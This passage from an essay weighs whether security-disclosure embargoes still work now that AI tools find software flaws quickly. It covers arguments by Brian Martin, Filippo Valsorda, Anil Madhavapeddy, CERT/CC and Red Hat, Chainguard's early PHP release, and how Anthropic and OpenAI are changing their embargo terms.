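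The calculation leaves out attackers who find the flaw and keep quiet, during which time the hospital doesn't know about the flaw and has no reason to disconnect the device. A long embargo is therefore easiest to defend when owners have no workaround, outsiders can't see the fix, and finding the flaw takes rare equipment or skill. If there is a workaround, telling the hospitals privately may be better, though each hospital told is one more that could leak the information. Anthropic's new limits make exceptions for flaws that can't be fixed quickly.

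The log contains no embargoes close to 200 days, so the 57% is an extrapolation. Meltdown's embargo lasted 216 days, but its developers wrote much of the fix in public. A firmware maker that works privately might do better. AI systems that can analyse finished software without its source code would reduce that advantage.

### Whether embargoes are finished

Brian Martin, who blogs as jericho, concluded after Dirty Frag that embargoes are dead. His argument covers all three routes. He says a report may pass through a couple of dozen people at a single company, including managers and lawyers. Hundreds and probably thousands of researchers read public code changes to look for security fixes. Independent discovery was also common long before AI, and in 2009 at least six finders reported the same Windows flaw. AI tools now do more of the searching, so more people who run them will find the same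 flaws.

Martin also grants that embargoes "can work", and that two vendors are much more likely to succeed than 20. His reasons support this milder claim better than the one in his title. In the 2026 log, 134 of 139 embargoes lasted until their agreed dates or ended less than a day early. He could fairly reply that most of those embargoes were short, and that the log can't show whether attackers already knew about the flaws.

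Filippo Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that projects used to owe researchers a prompt reply because researchers brought them scarce knowledge and kept it confidential. He thinks neither the knowledge nor the confidentiality is much use now that attackers can use a model to find the same flaws. He expects open models to catch up with the best restricted ones within one to three months. He thinks the hard part is working out which of a model's findings are real, and suspects that attackers have the same difficulty.

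That last point weakens his case against secrecy. If attackers are also struggling to separate real flaws from false alarms, a confirmed public report saves them that work. An embargo can therefore still withhold valuable confirmation, even when any model could produce a long list that includes the flaw. The value of that confirmation depends on how much effort attackers need to test such a list, and Chainguard's night of work on PHP suggests that some serious flaws already take little effort to confirm.

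InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a narrower argument by Anil Madhavapeddy about open-source projects. He argues that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits, so embargoes protect users less and projects need to fix and release faster. The two Linux embargoes that ended within hours in May fit his argument, though the outsider who ended the first said he had not used AI to find the flaw.

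CERT/CC accepts most of the same facts but draws a different conclusion. It wants short embargoes but warns against rushing, because a faulty or incomplete patch damages trust. Red Hat, which has to adapt fixes after others write them, argues more firmly for keeping the process. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) writes that AI's speed "cannot trump" the need for a process based on people and trust. Distributors have an obvious interest in advance notice, but so do the many users who rely on them for fixes.

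Chainguard, also a distributor, took the opposite course over PHP. It published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the rescheduled release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other companies in the group had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that those companies had seen only people probing for the flaw. InfoQ reported that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, which is consistent with either account. Barnes objected that no embargo can last if probing is enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

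Barnes is right about the general rule, and the PHP team had already agreed to move the date because of the leak. But Lorenc had seen his own staff find the flaw and build an exploit overnight, so he had good reason to think attackers could do the same. His choice to act alone was harder to justify, because releasing early gave attackers a fix to study while other distributors were still packaging theirs, and it mainly protected people who used Chainguard's builds.

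The AI companies have kept embargoes but are changing their terms. Anthropic is shortening them, and OpenAI wants to manage more carefully who is told and when. Both still act as though secrecy has some value, though both also benefit from a process in which they decide when to report. Zorz reports that OpenAI has also asked maintainers and operators how long embargoes should last and how to weigh telling many people early against the risk of a leak.

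Much of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds of flaws in mind. Martin and Madhavapeddy's arguments are strongest for a flaw in popular open-source code, where the fix is publicly visible and many people run similar tools. A 90-day embargo is hard to defend for that kind of flaw. Their arguments are much weaker for a flaw that one finder has reported to one vendor, who is writing the fix in private. Thousands of AI-found flaws will include both kinds, and a finder often can't tell at first which kind it has found.
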